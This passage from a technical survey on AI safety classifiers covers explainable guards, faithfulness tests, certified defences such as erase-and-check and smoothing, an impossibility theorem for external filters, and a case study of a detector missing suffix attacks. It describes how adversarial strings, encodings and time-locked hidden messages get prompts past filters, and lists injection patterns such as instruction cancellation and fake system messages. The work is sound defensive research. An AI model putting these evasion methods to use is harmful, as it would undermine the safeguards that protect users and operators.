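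Repairing a classifier by reading its feature labels is less dependable. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. This improved performance on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks but reduced it by 0.077 in a third. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

It is less clear whether feature analysis can predict a failure before anyone sees it. Kantamneni and colleagues' probe had already failed on French when they discovered that the "living room" feature was limited to English. Fomin's retention score requires the same training runs that reveal the poor held-out results. The question-mark case comes closest to a prediction, since Smith and colleagues found the fault in the data before seeing a probe fail and expected it to mislead one. But they fixed the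 data, so they did not measure how badly a probe trained on the faulty version would have performed.

Features might also help identify individual inputs that need closer checking. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs, including jailbreaks and text with speech-recognition errors, produce unusual feature activity in the main model. An operator could flag inputs that produce such activity, although the result concerns the main model's behaviour, not the errors of a separate filter.

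Testing whether feature labels can predict a classifier's mistakes would take little effort. Someone could read the classifier's feature list, write down which kinds of prompt it should misjudge, and only then run them. Harmless prompts in other languages would be a good place to start, because in Fomin's worked example, features labelled as foreign text added so much to the score of an English prompt. If the classifier flagged the foreign-language prompts far more often than their English equivalents, the labels would have correctly predicted a failure. If it did not, either the labels were wrong or the offset cancels those features.

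## Classifiers that give reasons for their decisions

Sparse autoencoder features let researchers look for a classifier's reasons after it has made a decision. Some guards instead give a reason with every verdict, by marking the offending words, adding up named warning signs, or writing out an argument before deciding.

A classifier's stated reason for a decision can be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. Suppose a classifier flags everything written in German, and it blocks a German request for malware with the explanation "This asks for malware." The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier would have blocked any German text. A reviewer who believed it would wrongly expect the classifier to allow harmless requests in German.

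### Marking the words

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, describe a guard called LEG that marks words. A small language model turns each token into a list of numbers, hᵢ, that depends on the surrounding text. One output layer reads each list separately and labels that token safe or unsafe. Another reads a weighted average of all the lists and labels the whole prompt:

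v = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The model learns how to set the weights αᵢ, which add up to 1. Training adjusts both output layers and the model beneath them together, so learning to mark words can also improve the verdict. But LEG doesn't use the marks to calculate the verdict, so it could mark one set of words and base its verdict on another.

Publicly available safety datasets label whole prompts rather than words, so Islam and Surdeanu had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label the words. They asked it why each prompt was safe, then why the same prompt was unsafe, each time requesting the words responsible. Because language models tend to go along with the premise of a question, the researchers used only prompts where GPT-4o-mini accepted the true premise and rejected the false one. They kept the words that appeared in both answers, which gave them word labels for 66% of Aegis-2.0, 86% of ToxicChat and 67% of WildGuardMix,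 another collection of harmful and harmless prompts. A human expert who marked 50 prompts from each collection agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini, mostly because they marked phrases of different lengths, such as "kill" and "kill someone".

The researchers used F1 to measure how closely LEG's marks matched GPT-4o-mini's. The largest version, with 304 million weights, scored 66% to 80% on the collection it was trained on and 38% to 77% on the others. They also tried two standard methods for explaining a trained classifier. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the changes in score, while SHAP averages each word's effect over many combinations of deletions. LIME scored at most 33% and SHAP at most 46%.

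This comparison favors LEG because LEG was trained on GPT-4o-mini's marks, whereas LIME and SHAP are meant to identify whatever the classifier uses. The F1 score measures how plausible a method's marks are by GPT-4o-mini's standards, so if a classifier relies on odd words, a method that faithfully marks them should get a low score.

### Adding up named signals

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, propose a score that a person can check by hand. Their Instruction Boundary Violation Score looks for several named kinds of phrases and adds a fixed number of points for each. An attempt to cancel earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, an imitation system message 3.1, a request to encode or disguise text 2.8, and a new role for the model 1.2. Some combinations add extra points, and some harmless contexts subtract points.

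In one of their examples, the attacker tells the model to drop its instructions and print a secret word in encoded form. The input scores 8.4, with 3.6 points for the first part, 2.8 for the second and 2.0 for the combination. This explanation is faithful by construction, because the score is the sum of these points. The breakdown also makes gaps easy to find. Another example, an open question about how to take over a computer and hide the evidence, scores only 0.9 because the rules give few points for a harmful subject alone.

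Akinrele and Gowda add the score to trained classifiers as an extra input. They trained on only 694 prompts and tested on familiar prompts and three unfamiliar mixtures. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hostile prompts and the F1 for harmless ones, in per cent:

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | HarmBench and ordinary instructions | Injections and harmless lookalikes | Qualifire |
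|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 59.5 | 49.6 | 80.8 | 67.3 |
| Word counts, warning phrases and violation score | 68.9 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 60.7 |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 95.4 | 74.8 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| RoBERTa and violation score | 95.4 | 74.9 | 60.6 | 63.7 |

The readable classifiers did much worse than RoBERTa on familiar prompts and on the first unfamiliar mixture. On the lookalikes, plain word counts did best, and they are readable too, since each word or pair of words has one weight. Adding the violation score to RoBERTa barely improved its F1, but it raised detection of the injections among the lookalikes from 11% to 28% at a 1% false-positive rate. In this combined classifier, the list of matched rules explains only part of the verdict, because most of the verdict comes from RoBERTa.

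A guard can also use the features of a sparse autoencoder as its named signals and block a prompt when enough features linked to jailbreaks are strongly active. This rule is just as easy to read, but it depends on the feature labels, which can be wrong or too broad.

### Writing out the reasoning

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, present ARBITER, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that argues both sides before it decides:

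1. It writes the best case that the prompt is safe, in up to 24 tokens.
2. It writes the best case that the prompt is unsafe, at the same length.
3. It compares the two cases, in up to 40 tokens.
4. It names the winner.
5. It gives the final label and, for an unsafe prompt, quotes the words responsible.

Earlier reasoning guards often learned from justifications that a larger model wrote after being given the correct label. ARBITER's base model writes its own training arguments from the prompt alone. Separate versions of ARBITER were trained on Aegis-2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, using LEG's word labels for the last step.

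The argument can be up to 88 tokens long, while the label takes one or two. If training averaged the penalty over all tokens, the label would count for only a percent or two of it. The team therefore averages the penalty within each part of the output and then weights the parts. The label and the quoted words each get a weight of 1, the winner 0.5 and the argument 0.1. This should help accuracy, but it does little to make the argument correct.

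Two annotators checked the arguments for 200 Aegis-2.0 prompts, half of them unsafe. The comparison in step 3 matched the final label about 85% of the time and the correct label about 80% of the time. ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that its labels would be right about 86% of the time on a balanced sample, so its labels seem to be more accurate than its written arguments. The named winner almost always matched the final label, so the mismatch arises between steps 3 and 4. Some comparisons may not have favored either side.

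### Testing whether the verdict depends on the reason

The usual test for quoted words is to delete them and run the guard again. If p is the guard's probability that a prompt is unsafe and p′ is the probability after the deletion, then over N prompts the average drop is

(1/N) Σ (p − p′)

For ARBITER trained and tested on Aegis-2.0, the average probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54 without the first quoted phrase and to 0.19 without any of the quoted phrases. On WildGuardMix it fell only to 0.88 and 0.56, so the quoted words leave out much of what the guard relies on, at least in that collection. Masking the three words LEG marked most confidently also had a smaller effect on WildGuardMix, where F1 fell from 88% to 78%, than on Aegis-2.0, where it fell from 88% to 38%.

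Both teams conclude that the explanations are faithful, and the cited words clearly matter. But neither team compares the effect of deleting those words with the effect of deleting the same number of other words. More seriously, a request to steal personal data may become harmless without the words "steal personal data", and any competent classifier should then change its verdict. So a list of harmful words picked by an unrelated model might pass this test nearly as well.

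The equivalent test for named signals is to remove one signal and recalculate. For the violation score, the rules determine the result. Without the request for encoding, the example that scored 8.4 points loses 2.8 points for that signal and 2.0 for the combination, leaving 3.6.

One way to test whether a classifier's verdict depends on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning, keep the prompt the same and check whether the verdict changes. Islam and colleagues report no such test. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports a similar one, on a guard that predicts the outcome of an AI agent's next action and gives the agent that prediction. When the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.5 points higher on safety and 10.5 points lower on task completion. When they inverted every prediction,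 the agent scored 90.1 out of 100 on safety but 13.7 on task completion. The predictions probably worked partly by making the agent hesitant, regardless of their content.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a harm in their reasoning and then label the prompt safe, or find nothing wrong and label it unsafe. A guard with ordinary fine-tuning made both mistakes, and its labels were less accurate on prompts where policy, reasoning and label fitted together poorly. Keeping only training examples whose label followed from the reasoning reduced both mistakes. However, reasoning that is consistent with the label may still be unfaithful, since a model could settle on a label early and then generate reasoning to match.

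A classifier can label an input correctly but explain the label badly. In an example from *TRACE*, a guard called Octopus correctly labels a prompt and its reply unsafe, but its explanation misses the passages that make them unsafe.

Checks on a classifier's stated reasoning can also miss whether that reasoning led to its decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in its activations and writes the reasoning out only on request. One annotator compared 100 of these texts with arguments from the teacher model the guard had learned from, and found that they usually had the same meaning. So the guard can reproduce its teacher's argument, but it may not have used that argument to decide.

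General reasoning models have been tested more directly. *BEAVER* (2025) starts from reasoning that has already reached a safe conclusion and calculates how likely the answer is to break the rule anyway. After two models had decided to refuse a toxic request, their answers were still risky in 5.8% and 3.0% of cases. After they had drafted secure code, the final code was risky in 22% and 49% of cases. The test used only ten prompts per task. A guard's one-word label is more like a refusal than a program, so its failure rate may be closer to the lower figures.

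A classifier's stated reasoning can also leave out what determined its decision. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that when models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. If guards behave similarly, one that relies on a shortcut, such as whether the input looks like an office email, will seldom mention it.

### What word-by-word credit cannot settle

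Methods such as SHAP give each word a share of the credit for a score. Consider two invented classifiers that respond to only two words, A and B. One flags a prompt that contains either word, and the other flags only a prompt that contains both:

| Words in the prompt | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

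For a prompt with both words, SHAP averages the effect of adding A before B and after B:

- Either is enough: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½
- Both are needed: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

B also gets ½ in both cases, so the two classifiers have identical explanations. But deleting A changes only the second classifier's decision.

Any formula has this problem if its shares add up to the difference between the prompt's score and the score with no words, and if it gives interchangeable words equal shares. Both conditions sound reasonable, but together they make every share here ½. A blocked user therefore can't always learn from such a formula whether the prompt would have passed without a particular word.

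The problem arises because the words interact. If a classifier only adds up one weight per word, SHAP's share for a word equals the effect of deleting it, but classifiers built on language models are more complex. An investigator can delete the word and run the classifier again, but this can also mislead. In the first invented classifier, either word is enough to trigger a flag, so deleting only one has no effect.

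### Whether readable designs give up accuracy

Both LEG and ARBITER have a control built on the same language model without the explanations. The table gives the F1 for unsafe prompts, in per cent, using the largest LEG:

| Trained on | Tested on | LEG's model, no marks | LEG | ARBITER's model, no reasoning | ARBITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-2.0 | Aegis-2.0 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
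| Aegis-2.0 | WildGuardMix | 76.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Aegis-2.0 | ToxicChat | 61.2 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| WildGuardMix | Aegis-2.0 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 59.3 | 61.7 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 74.5 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis-2.0 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 66.3 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 73.9 |

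Marking words did not hurt the largest LEG's performance, and the model beat its control in all nine comparisons. A version with 86 million weights did worse than its own control in four of the nine, so the benefit isn't universal.

ARBITER beat its control in eight rows, but the reasoning may not be why. The two also differed in their training penalty, with the control using the ordinary one and ARBITER the new weighted one. When the team trained the two-sided reasoning with the ordinary penalty, it did worse than no reasoning in eight of the nine rows. The team doesn't report a version with the new penalty and no reasoning, which would have separated the two effects. Reasoning is also slow, taking 664 milliseconds per prompt compared with 67 for a guard without it and about 15 for the largest LEG.

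A respectable F1 score can also coincide with a high rate of false alarms. ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix has an F1 of about 82% on Aegis-2.0, but it flags 38% of the harmless prompts there. On XSTest, the same version flags only 4.8% of the safe prompts that sound alarming and catches 97% of the unsafe ones.

### What the reasons are good for

A classifier's stated reason is most useful as a lead to check. *TRACE* describes a guard whose explanations suggested that it had been too cautious about a safe conversation and had failed to recognise harm in creative writing. A developer can test either suggestion with new prompts, whether or not the explanation reflects how the guard reached its decision.

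LEG's labelling method could also help find mislabelled data. GPT-4o-mini failed to support the official label under both questions for 14% to 34% of prompts, depending on the collection. Some of these failures must be the model's own mistakes, but a human reviewer could sensibly start with these prompts.

For a reason to be useful in an appeal, the words it cites must be the ones that caused the block, not just plausible ones. Otherwise, a user could rewrite the cited phrase and still be blocked. But accurate reasons also show attackers what to change, so an operator might show full explanations to the staff who handle appeals and give users only a general category.

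The reasons a classifier gives can also mislead staff. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unfaithful reasoning may lead users to overestimate how well they understand a model. ARBITER's instructions require it to quote unsafe words whenever it labels a prompt unsafe, so it is supposed to do this even when it wrongly flags a harmless prompt. A hurried reviewer may find the quoted words more convincing than a score alone.

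## What can be proved about a filter

Tests and explanations give evidence about inputs that somebody has tried. A mathematical proof can also cover untried inputs, which matters because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ prompts of just 50 tokens.

### What a proof would state

A proof about a classifier starts from its weights and shows that no input in a defined set changes the verdict:

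s(x) > τ for every x in S

Here s(x) is the score, τ is the threshold, and S might be every disguised version of one harmful request.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved statements like this about small neural networks for a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network reads five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed, and advises whether to turn. One proof shows that a network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far enough away. Here the set S is easy to write down as a range of distances, angles and speeds.

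Even so, the proofs were difficult because the networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the rest is simple algebra, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off combinations. Katz and colleagues' program succeeded because it could ignore most of the ReLUs. They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle with many true-or-false choices.

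NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular filter. The filter's size is the more immediate problem. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million weights, and according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), exact methods do not scale to modern language models. Approximate methods add a little error at each layer, until the result is too loose to be useful.

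S is also hard to define. For a photograph, S can be every image in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Text has no equivalent, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a translation can preserve it even if every token changes. An operator would like S to be every rewording with the same meaning, but deciding which texts belong in that set takes a reliable test of meaning, and anyone who had one could use it as the filter.

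### Proofs about the last layer

Kezins and colleagues avoid both problems by ignoring the text and most of the network. They run known toxic texts through a classifier, record the activations just before the final step, and draw a box around them. The final step is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, so the lowest raw score in the box is easy to calculate:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's limits for activation i. Suppose there are two activations, one between 1 and 3 and the other between 0 and 2, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1. The lowest raw score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the box contains points that the classifier would let through. If the second activation never exceeded 0.5, the lowest score would be 0.62, and the proof would cover the whole box.

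The team trained three classifiers, and in every arrangement of boxes they tried, the boxes contained points that the classifier would let through. In the arrangement with a single box, the box encloses every text used to draw it. Some of those texts scored 0.07 or less, so running the classifier on them would have revealed these failures without a proof. Other low-scoring points in a box may not correspond to any text.

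A second version fits bell curves to the activations and calculates what share of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. For the classifier built on BERT, an older language model, that share was 55% at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. A lower threshold raised it to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. Neither version covers the layers that turn text into activations, so neither guarantees anything about prompts outside the sample.

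### Erase-and-check

A guarantee about actual prompts is possible if S is narrow enough. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe a procedure called erase-and-check, for attackers who add tokens to a harmful request. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end, it works like this:

1. Run an ordinary filter on the whole prompt.
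2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added seven tokens, the version with seven erased is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must also flag the disguised prompt, whatever the seven tokens were. With d = 20, the guarantee covers about 10¹⁰⁰ disguised versions of each request and requires 21 checks. The proof doesn't depend on the filter's weights, so it holds for a filter of any size.

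Erasing helps against attacks that add tokens to a prompt. Kumar and colleagues attacked their own filter, a small language model, DistilBERT, that they had fine-tuned. Without erasing, 12 added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate to zero.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. These are the numbers of checks for a 100-token input with up to six added tokens:

| Where the added tokens can be | Checks |
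|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 1.3 billion |

On the researchers' test prompts, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, while the filter alone took a hundredth of a second. The researchers also offer faster versions that check only some of the erasures, but these have no guarantee.

Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would flag 10% of harmless prompts. The measured rates were lower, at 2% to 3%, partly because the team had trained DistilBERT on fragments of harmless prompts. But ChatGPT wrote those harmless prompts, and prompts from real users are messier.

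If the filter misses a plain request, erase-and-check may also miss every disguised version of it. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on undisguised requests, which was 100% for DistilBERT and 92% for Llama 2 used as a judge. The 100% was measured on 120 requests from AdvBench, the same collection that supplied the training data. The guarantee can be much weaker on unfamiliar requests. For Fomin's probe on the held-out HarmBench, it would be only 42.8%. The guarantee also doesn't account for false alarms, so a filter that flagged every input would have a guaranteed detection rate of 100%.

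The guarantee does not cover rewording. If an attacker rewrites a request as a story, erasing words from the story does not recover the original request.

### Newer certificates

Several recent defences use smoothing: they run a model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combine the results. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes one that runs the classifier on random samples of a prompt's tokens. Its guarantee covers changed tokens as well as added ones.

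Suppose that 40 tokens carry a request's meaning, each sample contains five of them, and the attacker changes three. The chance that a sample avoids all three changes is

(35 × 34 × 33) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.66

The attacker's changes can affect at most 34% of the samples. If the classifier flagged 90% of samples before the attack, it still flags at least 56%, so the majority verdict stays the same. With ten tokens per sample, only 41% of samples avoid the changes, which is too few to guarantee the verdict. Smaller samples give a stronger guarantee but leave the classifier less text to judge. The guarantee is only that the verdict won't change, so a wrong verdict can also be certified.

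Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that runs the main model on altered copies of the prompt, assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability after that many changes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also gives a guarantee on the probability of stopping an attack.

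*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, points out that when an attack doesn't fit the assumption, the operator is left with whatever the unprotected model does. Monitors that keep a running total of suspicion also depend on assumptions. A theorem shows that one rule for such totals detects a change as fast as possible for a given rate of false alarms, but it assumes that the total drifts down in ordinary traffic and up once an attack begins. Some attacks may not push it up. Operators can at least test these assumptions, for example by changing more and more of a known attack and seeing when it stops working.

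### Proofs from understanding the mechanism

If researchers knew how a network worked, they might be able to prove things about it without checking every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a tiny language model that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and reports the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could compare their proofs with the true accuracy. They found that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. They then wrote proofs that used more or less of this explanation:

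| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's main parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how each part works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Each shortcut reduces the computation the proof needs but lowers the accuracy it can establish, because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. If 100 irregularities each shift a score by 0.1 in a random direction, they mostly cancel and the total shift is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. In a deep network, the gap between the typical and worst cases can grow until the proof establishes nothing. Better explanations help, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to measure how good an explanation is.

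Gross and colleagues knew the right answer for every input and assumed that all inputs were equally likely. Proving how well a filter works would be much harder, even if researchers understood the filter fully, because nobody has a formula for which prompts are hostile or how often each will arrive.

### An impossibility theorem

Cryptographers have approached the question from the other side, by proving that some filters cannot work. The best-known result comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their main theorem has four premises:

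1. The filter is separate from the main model, cannot see its weights and runs much faster.
2. There is a varied source of innocent prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
3. The main model is one that the researchers specially constructed. It looks for a message hidden in each prompt, does the long computation needed to open it, and obeys it.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

It follows that some adversarial source can make this model produce harmful replies, using prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones.

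A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a fixed amount of computation that extra computers cannot speed up. The standard version starts with a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is n. For example, if n = 35 and r = 2, five rounds give 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. The final 11 is the remainder when 2³² is divided by 35. Someone who knows that 35 = 5 × 7 can replace the exponent 32 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1)(7 − 1) = 24, which is 8, and 2⁸ = 256 also leaves 11. In practice, n is enormous and t can be in the billions, but the shortcut still takes little computation. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, although cryptographers have relied on this assumption for decades.

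The filter fails because the adversarial prompts have the same distribution as the innocent ones, as far as any fast observer can tell. A program that writes varied prompts makes random choices, so it turns a string of random bits into a prompt. The innocent source uses truly random bits, while the adversarial source uses bits that hold a locked puzzle, which looks random until someone opens it. If a fast filter could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, anyone could quickly recognise a puzzle by turning the bits into a prompt and running the filter on it, which the fourth premise rules out.

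The filter's detection rate on these prompts is therefore practically the same as its false-positive rate. If it flags 1% of the innocent prompts, it catches about 1% of the attacks.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that some models cannot be protected by a fast outside filter, not that every deployed filter fails. An ordinary language model does not search for puzzles in the random choices behind a prompt, so the theorem's adversarial prompts would have no effect on it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that their model may be contrived, but reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, needs a filter that works for any model, so one counterexample is enough. That argument is good when the regulator can't trust a model's maker, but much weaker when a company filters prompts for a model it trained itself.

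Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far when it extends the result to any filter-based system.

Ball and colleagues also warn that contrived flaws can become real. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a weakness that had once looked purely theoretical. The theft is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it gives little indication of how likely such a model is.

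The theorem is also limited to filters that run much faster than the puzzle can be opened. If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take at most about t^ε steps, for some ε below 1. If t is a trillion and ε is 0.5, that is a million steps. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4 is much smaller than the models it might protect, but a filter that does a hundredth of the main model's work could still be too powerful for the theorem to apply. However, they also prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, no practical filter can tell the prompts apart, even one with more computing power than the model.

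Their experiments are less closely tied to the theorem. Of 1,097 known jailbreaks, 34% got past Llama Guard 2, an older guard. When the team encoded the prompts in simple ways, between 66% and 88% got through. Decoding them takes little computation, so the guard probably failed because of its training rather than its speed. The weakness still matters in practice, because a main model may be able to decode a disguised prompt that its filter cannot.

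### Filters that read activations or replies

The theorem doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the main model's internal activations. Once the constructed model has solved the puzzle, the harmful request is somewhere in those activations, where a probe might find it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals.

Even full access to a model does not guarantee that a defender can detect a hostile input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a model so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The defender sees the model's full description and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A defender with limited computing power can win for some simple kinds of model, such as decision trees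 with uniformly random inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a defender cannot always win for general circuits, a class broad enough to include neural networks. Because the attacker deliberately scrambles the model, the result applies more to tampered models than to ordinary jailbreaks.

A filter that reads replies, either alone or as part of whole exchanges, also has an advantage over an input filter. The model constructed in the main theorem answers the hidden request openly, so such a filter could recognise a harmful answer.

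In a separate theorem about output filters, Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful replies no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even a filter that runs for longer than the model. But they also construct the measure of harm, which takes far more computation to evaluate than the filter can do. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain customers. They agree that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, as in a plainly written recipe for a weapon.

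### Whether judgment can be separate from intelligence

From these theorems, Ball and colleagues argue that an AI system's judgment cannot be separated from its intelligence. They are arguing against any arrangement in which a powerful, untrusted model supplies the intelligence and a separate filter screens for safety. They apply the argument to Bengio and colleagues' proposal to guard more agentic systems with a "Scientist AI", a system built to explain the world without pursuing goals. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guard has to be just as intelligent. One possible answer is that the guard may be good at judging plans but, by design, unable to carry them out.

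The 2025 version put this claim in its title, and the 2026 version moved it to an appendix. The theorems support a narrower claim, that a judge who can't see inside a model can't vet every possible model. Activation probes are a partial exception to the broader claim. Developers train them separately from the main model, but the probes classify a prompt using the main model's internal representation of it.

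The 2026 version also concludes that a filter needs both access to the main model's internals and about as much computation as that model. But the main theorem rules out only filters that are both fast and external, so a fast filter that reads activations, like the probe in Anthropic's final cascade, may still be possible.

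## Learning from individual failures

A proof covers a whole class of inputs before any of them arrives. A case study starts at the other end, with an input that a classifier has already got wrong. The investigator takes one wrong decision, or a group of similar ones, and tries to find out what caused it and what would fix it. Done in full, this takes seven steps:

1. Save the exact input and the state of the system, including the classifier's version, threshold and random seeds.
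2. Run the input again to confirm that the error recurs.
3. Change one thing at a time, in the input or in the system, and note which changes reverse the decision.
4. Look for training examples that could have taught the classifier the mistake.
5. Propose a cause, and write down what else should happen if the proposal is right.
6. Intervene on that cause, and make a similar change elsewhere as a control.
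7. Test the repair on other inputs, both hostile and harmless.

A proposed cause of a failure still needs to be tested, even if it fits the facts. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes a way to test causes of a language model's own refusals. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They save the model's activations on the harmful prompt and copy them into its run on the harmless one, at one layer and one token at a time. If the model then refuses the harmless prompt, its refusal depends on something at that layer and token.

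### A detector that missed one family of attacks

Tehabsim and colleagues carried out most of these steps on MTK, the detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. With Llama-3 as the main model and the false-positive rate limited to 5%, MTK caught 0.2% of attacks in the SAA family, which add a machine-generated string to a harmful request.

Researchers ran a fixed version of MTK's published code, with the random seed its developers had set for each main model, and reproduced the developers' score for every prompt. The public release omitted the developers' procedure for setting a threshold, so the researchers had to substitute their own.

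The SAA prompts released with MTK share one underlying request, so MTK might simply have had trouble with that request. To check, the researchers ran their replacement set of 850 different requests with and without the added string:

| Main model | Detected with the string | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% |

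On the two Llama models, the string hides requests that MTK would otherwise catch. On Vicuna, MTK misses nearly all the requests even without the string, so the string can't be the main problem there. An investigator who looked only at the first column would probably assume one cause for all three failures.

The effect of the random seed was harder to trace because the seed controls three things: which reference prompts MTK uses, which attacks are in the test, and some random choices in the scoring. Over 50 seeds, detection of SAA with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. When the researchers redrew only the reference prompts and kept the test and scoring fixed, the range was still 0% to 100%, so the choice of reference prompts alone could make the detector catch all of these attacks or none.

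This also makes the good result for Mistral look lucky. MTK caught every SAA prompt in the test with the developers' seed, but the median over the 50 seeds was 30.3%. By average AUROC, the developers' seed ranked first for three of the main models and second for Llama-2. Such high rankings would be very unlikely if nobody had compared seeds, although Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the seed did so well.

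### How the reference prompts affect the score

At each layer of the main model, MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt. It then computes

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ, with j running from 1 to k

where k is the number of nearby harmless references it considers, and mⱼ is the number of malicious references closer than the j-th of them. Suppose k = 2 and the nearest references are, in order, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless. Then m₁ = 0, m₂ = 2 and r = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. This is just the average position of the two harmless references, which are first and fourth.

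An algorithm called an isolation forest then flags prompts whose pattern of r across the layers is unusual compared with that of harmless prompts. MTK therefore detects unusual prompts, which are not necessarily close to malicious ones. With Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references near them than harmless prompts did. This suggests that the reference set contained no malicious prompts resembling SAA prompts, and that adding some might help.

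### Replacing 200 reference prompts

To test this, the researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts in the SAA format, none of them from the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts from the collection that the originals came from. Each time they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% budget. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, then the average for the other eleven families, over three versions of the reference set:

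| References | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
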